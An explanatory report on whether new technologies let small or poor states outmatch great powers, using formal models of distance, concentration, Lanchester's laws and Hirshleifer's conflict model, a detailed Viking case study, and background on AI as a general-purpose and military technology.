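# Do major technological shifts let small or poor powers outmatch great powers? The historical cases and the case of AI

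## What counts as a small or poor power outmatching a great power?

A great power is a state whose population, wealth and armed forces put it among the strongest of its time and region. Weaker neighbours usually give way to it. *Small State Foreign Policy* (2017), an encyclopedia article, starts from the observation that small states find it harder than large ones to get what they want abroad. Wivel, Bailes and Archer trace the same expectation to Thucydides, the fifth-century BC Greek historian, for whom the strong did what they could and the weak put up with it.

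There are well-known exceptions. In 1016 the Danish prince Cnut conquered England, a richer and probably more populous kingdom than Denmark. By 1279 the Mongols, a people of herders, ruled all of China. Technology is a common explanation for such upsets, and often it is a means of transport. The Scandinavians had fast ships, and the Mongols had enormous herds of horses. Historians and political scientists disagree about how much these advantages mattered, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because the terms are loose. "Outmatching" a king can mean collecting a ransom from him or taking his throne, and "because of ships" is just as imprecise.

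### What power consists of

A state's power over a rival depends on five things. Population supplies soldiers, workers and taxpayers. Wealth buys equipment and feeds armies. Technology determines how much each soldier or worker can do, and organisation determines how much of these resources the state can put to use. Distance reduces that power, because an army far from home spends much of its strength on getting there and staying supplied. Theorists' lists vary. Kenneth Waltz, who founded the neorealist school of international relations, did not include distance in his list, which was population and territory, resources, military strength, economic capability, political stability and competence.

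Organisation is easy to underrate, but a country can invent a technology and still gain less from it than rivals who use it differently. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. The British were the best in the world with battleships, so they saw the carrier as a base for planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a moving airfield and changed naval warfare.

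Population and wealth need separate treatment because a single total hides the difference between them. Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, objects to the usual practice of ranking states by gross indicators such as population and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year). A large population produces a great deal, but it also consumes most of what it produces, and only the remainder is free for use against a rival. Beckley would therefore subtract a country's liabilities from its assets. A rough substitute for that sum is the product of GDP and GDP per head:

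power ≈ GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = GDP² ÷ population

Two hypothetical states have the same GDP of $1 trillion a year, but one has 100 million people who earn $10,000 each and the other has 10 million who earn $100,000 each. Beckley's formula, which multiplies GDP by GDP per person, gives the smaller state a score ten times higher because it has a tenth as many people to support from the same output. This improves on GDP alone but breaks down at the extremes. A microstate of half a million people earning $150,000 each would score slightly above the state of 100 million, even though it could not garrison one of that state's provinces. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026), part of an Australian think tank's index of national power, includes a forecast of Beckley's measure as an indicator with 0.83 per cent of the total weight.

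A small power is a state or people with far fewer inhabitants than its rival, whether rich or poor per head. A poor power is one with far less wealth than its rival, whatever its population. The Dutch Republic of the seventeenth century was small and rich. China was poor and very large when it fought American forces in Korea in 1950. The Mongols were both small and poor.

A small rich state can buy ships, fortresses and foreign soldiers, but it cannot easily replace a lost army or spare the men to hold a conquered country. A large poor state can keep fighting after losing several armies, but it struggles to arm its soldiers well or move them far. The same invention will not help both, because a machine that lets one person do the work of ten is worth most to a state short of people, while a weapon that costs almost nothing is worth most to a state short of money.

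Both terms are relative to a rival, and definitions that ignore this have caused scholars trouble. *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship* (Long 2017) describes half a century of attempts to define the "small state" that produced no consensus. Some writers set population limits, which were clear but arbitrary. Others asked whether a state could influence the international system as a whole, or how its own leaders saw it. Mexico is hard to classify. It had 113 million people and the world's eleventh-largest economy when Long wrote, so calling it small makes little sense, yet its relationship with the United States is plainly unequal. Long would drop the category and study unequal relationships instead. Dropping it is unnecessary as long as the rival is named, but Long is right that size should be judged within a relationship. This approach also allows for two states to be very unequal in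 arms and much less so in trade.

A further complication in Long's account is that a great power rarely brings all its strength to one conflict. The weaker side may be fighting for its existence while the stronger side has several other problems to deal with, and these differences in attention and political will can partly offset a difference in resources. Anyone who credits an upset to a new technology therefore has to show that the great power made a serious effort to win.

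### Four degrees of outmatching

A small or poor power outmatches a great power by getting the better of it in one of four ways, each demanding more of the weaker side than the last.

- Extracting payment: from 991 English kings paid Scandinavian fleets large sums in silver to stop raiding.
- Holding it off: North Vietnam outlasted the American forces sent against it, which withdrew in 1973.
- Conquering it: the Mongols destroyed the Song dynasty in 1279 and governed its lands.
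- Replacing it as the leading power: Britain, with far fewer people than France, became the leading power after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815.

A raider who wants payment only has to do damage and get away before the king's army arrives. A defender has to make the war not worth continuing for the attacker, and can do that while losing most of the battles. Conquest is harder because the winner has to stay, which takes garrisons, tax collectors and usually many local people who will cooperate. To replace a great power, a state needs an economy that can sustain leadership for decades, which it can't gain from a single campaign. A technology can therefore be enough for one of these aims and nearly useless for another. Fast ships, for example, help raiders rob monasteries but are little help in collecting taxes.

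A successful power also does not have to pass through every degree in order. Britain replaced France without conquering it, and many raiders took silver and never tried for more.

Much of the disagreement about small powers comes from confusing different degrees of outmatching. Vietnam beat the United States in the sense of holding it off, but the United States remained the strongest state in the world, so the war is no evidence that a small, poor country can take a great power's place. People also make the opposite mistake. Frankish kings paid the Vikings tribute, so someone who says the Vikings never outmatched them because their kingdoms survived is treating conquest as the only test.

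### Three claims about what technology did

A claim such as "ships explain the Vikings" can mean that ships made Viking victories possible, that ships caused Scandinavians to start raiding, or that ships gave them a lasting advantage. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

To show that a technology made victory possible, a historian has to argue that the same people would have failed without it. The historian can start with physical limits, such as how far a ship could sail, how much it could carry, and how shallow a river it could enter. The claim gains support if the same people lost wherever the tool was no use, or had always lost before they acquired it. It weakens if they won just as often without it. Even strong evidence shows only that the tool was necessary, since other peoples may have had the same tool and conquered nobody.

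The claim that a technology caused the attempt depends on timing and motive. Barrett (2008), in *What caused the Viking Age?*, discusses ships under "technological determinism" and rejects their traditional place among the causes. Ashby (2014), in *What really caused the Viking Age*, agrees, arguing from both chronology and logic that better ships cannot have caused the Viking Age, even if it could not have happened without them. Ships let people cross the sea but don't give them a reason to raid. Barrett suggests that the raiders came from a surplus of young men who wanted treasure so that they could marry and set up house, but the argument about ships would stand even if that were wrong. Skre, in *The Beginning of the Viking Age in the West*, draws a similar distinction, crediting earlier scholars with identifying the long-run conditions that the raids required, then looking to particular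 coalitions and conflicts to explain why and where they happened.

We can tell whether an advantage lasted only by looking at what happened after rivals had time to copy the technology or counter it. Horowitz gives the example of the machine gun, which helped armies attack when only one side had it. When both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the stalemate of the First World War. Someone judging its effects in 1900 would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Long rule over a conquered country is weaker evidence of a lasting advantage than it seems, because rulers can keep what they took after the original advantage has gone. Spain governed Mexico for three hundred years, but long before that rule ended, the Spanish were no longer the only people there with horses and steel.

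### What AI is and why it bears on armies and economies

This report covers artificial intelligence because many people expect it to change how states fight and how they get rich. An AI model is a program that has learned from examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers train a model by feeding it vast amounts of text, images or other data. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, which are called weights.

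The main stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. These chips, together with the software and facilities needed to run them, are usually called compute. The report put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights, however, are a file. Some developers publish theirs, and anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines. It is unusual for a technology that has shaped wars to be so expensive to develop but so cheap to copy. A second battleship, for example, cost about as much as the first.

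An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. MIT's *What is agentic AI today* describes language models that use tools to interact with digital and physical systems. A chatbot asked about a faulty program gives advice, while an agent can run the program, change the code and test whether the change worked. Researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the complexity of the software tasks agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls agents increasingly powerful, common and economically important, and notes a growing number of incidents involving them.

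General-purpose technologies, as economists call them, raise productivity across many industries, as the steam engine and electricity did. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists three traits they share: they apply broadly, keep improving, and make other inventions possible. AI has all three, and firms already use it in manufacturing, logistics, finance and scientific research. The largest gains from such technologies tend to come late, through the inventions they lead to, so early productivity figures are a poor guide to who will benefit most. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that AI's effects depend on who owns the infrastructure and who can get energy and computing power, and states differ widely in both.

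Horowitz classes AI as an "enabler", closer to the combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. It can steer drones and vehicles without a human operator, sort information (as in Project Maven, an American programme for analysing drone video), and support command by making forecasts from large amounts of data and proposing what to do. Airbus' *AI agents a new paradigm of military decision making* (2026) describes agents that would help commanders who have more drone footage and intelligence reports than they can review. Airbus sells such systems, so its account is better evidence of what the industry is building than of how well it works in battle. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems that each do one task. Today's models do many, which makes the comparison with electricity even more apt.

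Military and economic power are connected, because a state cannot keep a military lead for long without an economy to support it. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models competition between states, assumes that AI agents will become an instrument of national power as they improve. Horowitz left open which states would gain. If armies can easily borrow from commercial AI, the technology should spread fast and narrow the gaps between them, but it should widen those gaps if only the richest can afford the computing.

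The contests that people compare with AI begin with the Viking raids of the late eighth century. The dates below mark the main period of each contest, but some of the tools are much older. Steppe peoples, for example, were shooting from horseback more than a thousand years before Genghis Khan.

| Contest | Main period | Change in tools or transport | Smaller or poorer side | Larger or richer side |
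|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viking raids and conquests | c. 790–1066 | Fast, shallow sailing ships | Scandinavian war bands and kingdoms | English and Frankish kingdoms |
| Mongol conquests | 1206–1279 | Mounted archers with many spare horses | Mongols | Jin and Song China, the Khwarazmian Empire |
| Iberian expansion | 1492–c. 1600 | Ocean-going ships, guns, steel | Portugal and Castile | Aztec and Inca empires, states around the Indian Ocean |
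| Dutch expansion | c. 1580–1670 | Cheap cargo ships, armed trading companies | Dutch Republic | Spain and Portugal |
| First Industrial Revolution | c. 1760–1840 | Steam power, machine-made textiles | Britain | France |
| Second Industrial Revolution | c. 1870–1914 | Steel, chemicals, electricity | Germany and the United States (poorer per head at the start) | Britain |
| Modern weapons | 1906 onwards | Dreadnought battleships, nuclear weapons, guided missiles | Varies by weapon | Varies by weapon |
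| Cheap drones and AI cyber tools | 2020s | Mass-produced drones, automated hacking | Ukraine, among others | Russia, among others |
| Advanced AI | 2022 onwards | General-purpose models and agents | Most states | United States and China |

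## How can a new technology cancel an advantage in numbers and wealth?

A new technology rarely gives a small power more people or a poor one more money, at least at first. But it can help the weaker side bring more of its strength to where the fighting happens, or make each of its soldiers more effective. It can also change how much each side gains by fighting. Economists and mathematicians have built simple models of these effects. The models leave out most of what happens in a war, as well as the slow industrial growth by which one state replaces another as the leading power. But they can be used to calculate how large a technological advantage the weaker side needs, which varies a good deal with the kind of fighting.

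### Distance and transport

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding argued that a state is strongest at home and that its usable force falls with distance. Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016), in *Risk Distance*, describe the diagram that went with the argument. It shows a world of two countries on an endless straight line, with each country's strength sloping down from its home. In the simplest version,

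strength at distance d = strength at home − (c × d)

where c, the loss-of-strength gradient, is the strength that a state loses with each kilometre. Most of the loss comes from supply lines, which grow longer and more complicated with distance, as Logistics in War's *the furthest the weakest how logistics creates national power* (2018) explains.

Suppose that a great power has a strength of 100 at home, a small power has 40, and they are 1,000 kilometres apart. Each loses 8 units of strength for every 100 kilometres its forces travel from home. The great power's army would reach the small power's home with a strength of 20 and face 40, so the small power is safe there. The small power is also stronger anywhere within 125 kilometres of its home. If it then builds ships that cut its own loss to 1 for every 100 kilometres, the zone in which it is stronger extends to about 222 kilometres.

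Better transport helps a small power only while its rival lacks it. If the great power has the ships instead, or if both have them, the great power arrives with 90 and wins easily, because distance no longer protects the small power.

Distance also affects what each side has to spend. Hionis, in *Nonparasitic Warlords and Geographic Distance*, models two warlords at opposite ends of a line and finds that the one nearer the fighting hires fewer warriors. Boulding later came to think that distance was becoming less important, but scholars still use his loss-of-strength gradient. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) revisits an old dispute over whether equal or unequal power is more likely to lead to conflict, and argues that researchers who leave out the gradient misjudge the two sides' relative power.

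The straight line is crude because 100 kilometres of mountains and 100 kilometres of calm sea are very different obstacles. A state can also start its curve away from home by keeping forces at a base near the enemy. A more serious limit is that a flatter curve never gives the small power more strength than it had to begin with. Even with perfect transport, it would reach the great power's capital with 40 against 100. Small peoples have still robbed great powers at home, because the great power's full strength of 100 was never all in one place.

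### Concentration against a dispersed defence

A hypothetical kingdom has 6,000 soldiers and 30 landing places on its coast. If the king does not know where an attack will come, the best he can do is station 200 soldiers at each. A fleet then lands 1,000 raiders at one of them. The raiders outnumber the defenders there five to one, even though the kingdom has six times as many soldiers as there are raiders.

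Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a formula for this kind of attack. For a single landing place it comes to

force that gets through = A − (B × D ÷ N)

where A is the number of attackers, D the total number of defenders, N the number of places they must guard, and B the number of attackers it takes to overcome one defender. If the answer is negative, nobody gets through. In open country, with B at 1, the raiders lose 200 and 800 get through. An old military rule of thumb puts B at 3, since soldiers who advance are more exposed than soldiers who stay behind cover, and then 400 get through. If walls raise B to 6, the 200 defenders can stop 1,200 attackers and the raid fails. The walls have reversed the result without adding a soldier.

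A new kind of ship can reverse the advantage again. Suppose a shallower hull lets the raiders use 60 landing places, including some far up rivers. The king can now post only 100 soldiers at each. Even behind walls, those soldiers can stop at most 600 raiders, so at least 400 get through.

The formula assumes that the defender cannot guess the target and that no help arrives during the battle. If soldiers from five neighbouring landing places reach the one under attack, the raiders face 1,200 men and lose their advantage. The raiders have to leave before that happens, so concentration explains Viking raids much better than it explains conquest.

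Great powers can use concentration too. Garfinkel and Dafoe apply their model to the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies ran a long disinformation campaign about where they would land, so German commanders had to spread their troops over many possible beaches. The Allies far outnumbered the Germans where they landed but still suffered several times as many casualties, because landing from the sea is so hard. Simply sending more men would not have solved this, because Sword Beach was already congested.

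Walls are also a weaker defense than they seem, because the king needs one at every landing place. If he can afford only 15, the raiders will land at one of the 15 places without a wall. France had a similar problem with the Maginot Line, its chain of forts in the east. The line did not extend along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany's plan of attack in 1940 took advantage of that gap.

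### Numbers against quality

In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for what happens once two forces meet. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, writes them for a red army of R soldiers and a green army of G. Each red soldier puts r enemies out of action in a unit of time and each green soldier puts out g, so that

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

The quantity rR² − gG² then stays the same throughout the battle. If it starts out positive, only green can ever fall to zero, so red must win. Each side's fighting strength is therefore

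effectiveness per soldier × (number of soldiers)²

Under the square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force does more damage and also loses a smaller fraction of itself to each enemy shot. If 1,000 soldiers fight 3,000, the larger army's numbers give it nine times the strength, so each soldier in the smaller army has to be nine times as effective to match it.

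Under Lanchester's linear law, an army's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, so an army outnumbered three to one needs only three times the enemy's effectiveness to match it. This law suits hand-to-hand combat, which *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes as a series of one-on-one duels. Most of the larger army has to wait behind the men who are fighting. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) also applies a linear law to modern indirect fire, such as shells that gunners fire into an area without seeing their targets. The shells hit more soldiers in a crowded area, so a larger force takes more losses. The square law applies to direct fire, where every soldier can aim at any enemy.

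A technology can therefore change which of Lanchester's laws applies as well as how effective each soldier is. If both sides replace swords with rifles, numbers count for more and the small power is worse off. It gains only if its own rifles are much better or its rival has none. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that a large army can make up for poor skill with a modest increase in numbers under the square law, but not under the linear law.

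Speed can partly take the place of better weapons. In MacKay's example, the reds have twice as many soldiers and the greens are three times as effective. The reds win if both armies fight all at once, but if the greens fight each half of the red army in turn, the greens win with nearly 60 per cent of their force left. In the battle of 1,000 against 3,000, the smaller army would need to be three times as effective to match its enemy, instead of nine times, if it fought three groups of 1,000 separately. An army on horseback can often choose when to fight, so it has a better chance of meeting a divided enemy than an army on foot.

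MacKay adds another case that favours a small, well-armed force. When a few very effective soldiers face a crowd, they can easily find targets, while most of the crowd cannot get a shot at anyone. The early part of such a battle may follow the linear law even though everyone is aiming. The small force may still lose once it is worn down.

Real battles fit these equations poorly. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) tests the square law on German forces at Kursk, a tank battle in 1943, and finds that the law's predictions are less accurate than simply using the average. The predictions are better for American forces at Iwo Jima. MacKay expects poor fits because nobody collects accurate figures during the continuous killing that the equations describe, and where good figures exist, the battle was probably a series of smaller fights.

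Researchers have also estimated the exponent from battle data. One analysis of many battles, which MacKay cites, implies that strength rises with numbers to the power of about 0.7. A force a third the size would then need only a little more than twice the effectiveness. But the best-fitting exponents differ so much between battles that MacKay thinks this type of model is of little use for predicting any single battle. The figures of three and nine are useful for comparing kinds of fighting, but not for planning a battle.

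### The paradox of power

Lanchester took the size of each army as given, but states choose how much to spend on fighting, and a poor state may spend a much larger share of its resources than a rich one. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that this is why poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position against richer or larger ones.

In Hirshleifer's model, whose equations Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, sets out step by step, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything that the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and they split the pool according to their fighting efforts, F₁ and F₂:

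share of side 1 = F₁ᵐ ÷ (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

Economists call this a contest success function. It gives each side's share of the prize, or its chance of winning all of it. The exponent m, called decisiveness, measures how much an advantage in arms helps. A side with twice its rival's arms gets two thirds of the prize if m is 1, and 94 per cent if m is 4.

The poor side fights harder because it has more to gain. Producing one more unit adds a little to a pool that it must share, but spending that unit on arms gets it a larger share of everything the rich side has produced.

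In this hypothetical example, the rich side starts with 400 and the poor side with 100, and each chooses its best reply to the other.

| | m = 1 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rich side's spending on fighting | 124 | 153 |
| Poor side's spending on fighting | 100 | 100 |
| Pool left to divide | 276 | 247 |
| Rich side's final income | 153 | 209 |
| Poor side's final income | 124 | 38 |

The poor side puts everything it has into fighting in both columns. When m is 1, it ends with more than it started with, and the rich side's lead shrinks from 4:1 to about 1.2:1. When m is 4, the poor side takes only 15 per cent of the pool, and the rich side's lead grows to about 5.5:1 even though the rich side loses nearly half of what it had.

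*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) shows that a milder inequality can disappear. If the sides start with 250 and 150 and m is 1, each spends 100 on arms and ends with 100. It also shows that the side with the less productive economy tends to arm more, because it gives up less output when it diverts resources to arms. If both sides have the same resources but one produces four times as much from each unit, and m is again 1, the less productive side buys twice as many arms as the other and takes two thirds of the pool.

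Decisiveness (m) depends partly on technology. Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that Lanchester's equations are the extreme case, in which m is infinite and the stronger force always wins. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, explain decisiveness as the lethality of the stronger side's weapons and cite Vietnam's success against the United States as an example of the kind of case Hirshleifer describes. A weapon that settles wars in one battle should therefore help the rich even if the poor have it too, while anything that lets the weaker side hide or hold out should help the poor.

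The 1989 article also offers a different function for wars in which there are refuges, information is poor and victors tire. Under this function, success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, and a side that commits nothing can still keep something. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and the side that values it less doesn't fight. This fits Long's point that unequal will can partly offset unequal resources.

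Laboratory experiments give the model some support. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, ran 24 experiments with 279 people. The participants mostly behaved as self-interested players would, though they cooperated somewhat more than the theory predicts, especially when they kept the same partner. Clarke and Sopher found that people spent more than predicted on preparing for a fight, then often compromised when fighting would have paid better. But experiments with students playing for small sums are weak evidence about governments, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no estimates of the function from real conflicts when they wrote.

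The assumption of a common pool is also strong, since it puts everything the rich side produces within the other side's reach. Raiders who can rob only the coast have much less to gain. No people can put all its resources into fighting for long, because it also has to feed its soldiers.

### What happens as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the result often changes when both sides double their forces. Their full formula includes a limit on how many attackers can usefully fight in one place. For the kingdom with 30 landing places, this example assumes, again for illustration, that the limit is 2,000, that it takes three raiders to overcome one defender, and that the defenders keep their six-to-one advantage throughout.

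| Raiders | Defenders | Defenders at each place | Raiders who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 200 | 400 |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 400 | 800 |
| 3,000 | 18,000 | 600 | 200 |
| 4,000 | 24,000 | 800 | 0 |

As both forces grow, the raiders gain at first because they can put all their extra men in one place. Once that place is full, further raiders have to land elsewhere, while the defence keeps getting thicker everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. A small power should therefore gain most from raiding a rich country with thin defences, and should stop gaining once that country can afford to guard every target.

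The search for software flaws follows the same pattern. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it first. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 20 at random, the attacker can expect to have 16 that the defender has missed. If each side finds 50, that number rises to 25. It falls to 9 if each finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100. The defender does better if both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, but worse if programmers keep adding new ones.

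Missile attacks on a warship probably work differently. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its missile, an average of two missiles get through when 10 face 10 interceptors, and 20 get through when 100 face 100. The defender can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would start to get in each other's way. Firing two at each missile would cut the 20 to four, but the defender would have to buy twice as many interceptors as the attacker has missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defensive drones might do better, since they can hover and deal with several attackers in turn.

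### When a technology favours the weaker side

The models imply that the technology has to be cheap, especially for a poor power. If a new weapon makes each soldier nine times as effective but triples the cost per soldier, a poor state with a fixed budget can equip only a third as many soldiers. Under the linear law its army is three times as strong as before, but under the square law it is no stronger, because the loss of numbers cancels the gain. A small rich state can pay the higher price without shrinking its army.

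The rival also has to be slow to copy the technology. If an army of 3,000 gets the same weapon as an army of 1,000, it regains its full advantage in numbers, and a great power that acquires its neighbour's ships can use them to invade. Copying may take a long time even when the design is no secret, as the Royal Navy's slowness with its own aircraft carriers suggests. To gain more than plunder from a single campaign, a small power has to use that delay to take something it can still hold after the rival catches up.

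Finally, a countermeasure has to be costly compared with the attack it stops. This comparison is called the cost exchange. The raiders need one fleet, and the king needs walls at 30 landing places. If a wall costs a tenth as much as the fleet, full protection costs three times as much as the attack. That would ruin a kingdom no richer than the raiders, but one with six times their wealth can afford it and will be safe once the walls are up. A great power would have much more trouble with a cheap weapon that forces it to spend a hundred times what the attacker spends, as some drones may do.

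## Did ships let the Vikings outmatch the kingdoms of western Europe?

The Vikings were Scandinavians who raided, traded and settled overseas between about 790 and 1066. Their strongest opponent in the west was the Frankish Empire, which covered most of modern France, the Low Countries and western Germany. England was several kingdoms at first and became a single, rich one in the tenth century. The Scandinavians had fewer people and much less silver than the Franks, and no standing armies until late in the period. The usual explanation for their success is their ships.

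### What the ships could do

A longship was a narrow warship with one square sail and oars for nearly everyone aboard. The Viking Ship Museum's *Skuldelev 2* describes one built near Dublin in about 1042, with 60 oars and a crew of 65 to 70. The largest Viking ship yet found, Roskilde 6, was 37 metres long but needed only about 84 centimetres of water, according to Medieval.eu's *Viking Sails and How to Make Them*. Such ships could cross the North Sea, travel far up the Seine and land their crews on an open beach. Ships with deeper hulls would have needed harbours, which are much easier to guard than a whole coast.

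The ships' speed depended on the wind. The Viking Ship Museum's *Trial voyages and voyage documentation* reports that a replica cargo ship sailing from Denmark to Norway in 2003 kept up a pace of 108 nautical miles (200 kilometres) a day with the wind behind it. But it had to shelter from a headwind, so the whole trip took seven days, at an average of 27 nautical miles (50 kilometres) a day. An army marching with carts covered perhaps 25 kilometres a day. The ship was therefore about eight times as fast as an army when the wind was behind it, and about twice as fast over the whole trip.

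Viking commanders could travel far and fast, but they could not count on arriving on a particular day. Barrett estimates from medieval texts that the voyage from Norway to Ireland took less than two weeks. In 2007, a replica of the Dublin longship took about six weeks to get from Roskilde in Denmark to Dublin, on a longer route and in bad weather. Smithsonian Magazine's *Raiders or Traders?* describes how the crew repaired a broken rudder strap at sea and then carried on at nine knots with hardly any sail up.

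Ships reduced the loss-of-strength gradient for the Scandinavians, so they could fight far from home without losing much strength. Their opponents had few warships at first and could not easily strike back at Scandinavia.

### What a warship cost

Longships took a great deal of labour, most of it to make cloth. The archaeologist Lise Bender Jørgensen, whose work appears in Medieval.eu's *The Introduction of Sails to Viking Scandinavia*, estimates that the sail, clothes and blankets for a warship with a crew of 65 to 70 needed more than 1.5 tonnes of wool and 50 to 60 years of labour. A cargo ship, which had a much smaller crew, needed well over 200 kilograms of wool and about 10 years of labour. The University of Bergen's *Sails* estimates that a sail of 100 square metres took about four years of full-time work and the wool of 150 to 200 sheep. If both estimates are right, a warship crew's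 clothes and blankets took far more work than the sail.

Medieval.eu estimates that the hull of a ship like Roskilde 6 took only three years of work. This looks like a mistake, because the site also reports that modern builders spent 24,000 to 28,000 hours, or 14 to 17 working years, on the replica of the smaller Dublin longship. Even with the higher figure for the hull, the cloth took three or four times as much labour.

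These figures give a rough idea of how much labour a royal fleet required. Cnut reportedly invaded England in 1015 with 200 ships. If they were all like the Dublin longship, they required 13,000 to 15,000 person-years of work, in a country of perhaps 500,000 to 650,000 people. That is a year's labour from 2 or 3 per cent of the population. A king could manage it over several years, while a local chief would have struggled to equip more than a few ships.

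A society with little silver could still build and equip ships, because the work mostly took wool, timber and time. People could do much of the spinning and weaving on farms, but some of the work was more organised. *1,000-year-old massive textile factory unearthed in Denmark* (Brooks, 2026) describes a site at Søften, in use at some time between 600 and 950, where archaeologists found more than 80 pit houses, the sunken huts that served as workshops and homes. The site had only one ordinary residence, which suggests that a powerful person was in charge. The excavators do not yet know what kinds of cloth people made there, so it is too early to say that they made sails.

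### From raids to ransoms and settlement

The early raids were small. Three ships landed at Portland in southern England in about 789, and raiders attacked the monastery of Lindisfarne in 793. Barrett describes larger fleets in the following decades, with 13 ships off Francia in 820 and two fleets of 60 ships each in Ireland in 837. Viking armies then began to stay through the winter, in Ireland from 841, in England from 850 and in Francia from 852. Winter camps gave them bases close to their targets, so they no longer had to cross the sea for every campaign.

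Larger Viking armies could demand money from kings. *The Frankish Tribute Payments to the Vikings and their Consequences* (Coupland 1999) reconstructs the payments made under Charles the Bald, who ruled the western Frankish kingdom from 840 to 877. The sums below are those that contemporaries recorded.

| Year | Pounds of silver | Recipients and reason |
|---|---|---|
| 845 | 7,000 | A fleet near Paris, after the king's army fled |
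| 861 | 5,000 | A fleet under Weland, hired to attack other Vikings on the Seine |
| 862 | 6,000 | Vikings from the Seine, hired by a Frankish commander against the Bretons |
| 866 | 4,000 | A fleet on the Seine, after it defeated the king's troops |
| 877 | 5,000 | A fleet on the Seine, soon after another Frankish army had defeated the king's |

A pound was worth 240 pennies and a piglet cost about four, so the payment of 845 would have bought about 420,000 piglets. But such sums were bearable when spread over a kingdom. In 866 a free peasant household paid at most seven pennies and an unfree one usually four, which Coupland considers affordable for all but the poorest. Merchants had to give a tenth of their property.

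Critics at the time said that tribute disgraced the kingdom, and many later historians have said that it encouraged the Vikings to come back. Coupland disagrees with much of this criticism. The fleet that Charles paid in 866 did leave, and he did not have to pay another tribute for eleven years. Hiring Weland went less smoothly. His price rose from 3,000 pounds to 5,000 while Charles was collecting the money. Weland's men then beat the Vikings on the Seine and took 6,000 pounds from them. The defeated Vikings attacked Meaux to recover their losses.

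Charles paid partly because he had other enemies. His brother Louis had invaded in 858, and some of the nobles who joined Louis had not returned to Charles's side when Weland's fleet arrived. Frankish princes also used Vikings against each other. According to two contemporary accounts, Charles's half-brother Lothar encouraged Danish raids in the 830s to weaken their father, the emperor. So the Vikings made a great power pay them, but they rarely faced its full strength.

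The Danes had already held the Franks off once. In 810, while Charlemagne was reportedly planning to invade Denmark, a Danish fleet of about 200 ships landed in Frisia, on the coast of the modern Netherlands. The Frisians paid the Danes 100 pounds of silver, according to TheCollector's *The Vicious Viking Tax of Danegeld That Bankrupted Anglo-Saxon England*. Charlemagne, the strongest ruler in western Europe, marched north but did not conquer Denmark. Luck evidently played a part, since one of the Danish king's own men murdered him and the next king made peace.

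The Vikings made their first conquests in England. A large army landed in 865, and within fifteen years Vikings had taken most of the country, including the kingdoms of Northumbria and East Anglia. The area they settled in the north and east later became known as the Danelaw. But these kingdoms were small, and none was a great power on the scale of Francia. In Francia, the Vikings' main territorial gain was Normandy, which began in 911 when a Frankish king granted land to the Viking leader Rollo in return for keeping other Vikings out.

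### Were ships a cause or only a precondition?

Barrett argues that ships cannot explain why the Viking raids began around 790, because similar expeditions were possible centuries earlier. Weapons from a bog at Nydam in Denmark indicate that large armies were travelling long distances by boat in the fourth century. In the fifth century, the Anglo-Saxons sailed to Britain from northern Germany and Denmark, possibly in greater numbers than the later Viking settlers.

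Barrett also thought that Scandinavians might have had sails for several centuries before the raids, but many scholars now prefer a later date. The Centre for Textile Research's *Textile resources in Viking Age landscapes (TriVaL)* puts the introduction of the sail in the seventh century, and Museum Vest's *The Sail* puts it in the eighth. The best early evidence from the Baltic is a ship buried at Salme in Estonia in about 750. It had a keel, which a sailing ship needs to stay upright. In ERR News's *Salme Yields Evidence of Oldest Sailing Ship in Baltic Sea*, the excavator, Jüri Peets, says that it certainly used sails. Bengtsson's *Sailing Rock Art Boats* argues for a much earlier date, partly from Bronze Age carvings that may show masts but are harder to interpret than a keel.

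If the first sails date from around 700, large sailing fleets would have been fairly new in 793, and the sail would be more important than Barrett allows. Andersson Strand (2021), in *Weaving Textiles*, supports this view by noting an increase in textile tools and specialised workshops between 700 and 900. Even so, decades passed between the first sails and the first recorded raids, and the Anglo-Saxons had already crossed the North Sea in force without the ships of the Viking Age. The sail probably made raiding easier and more frequent without starting it.

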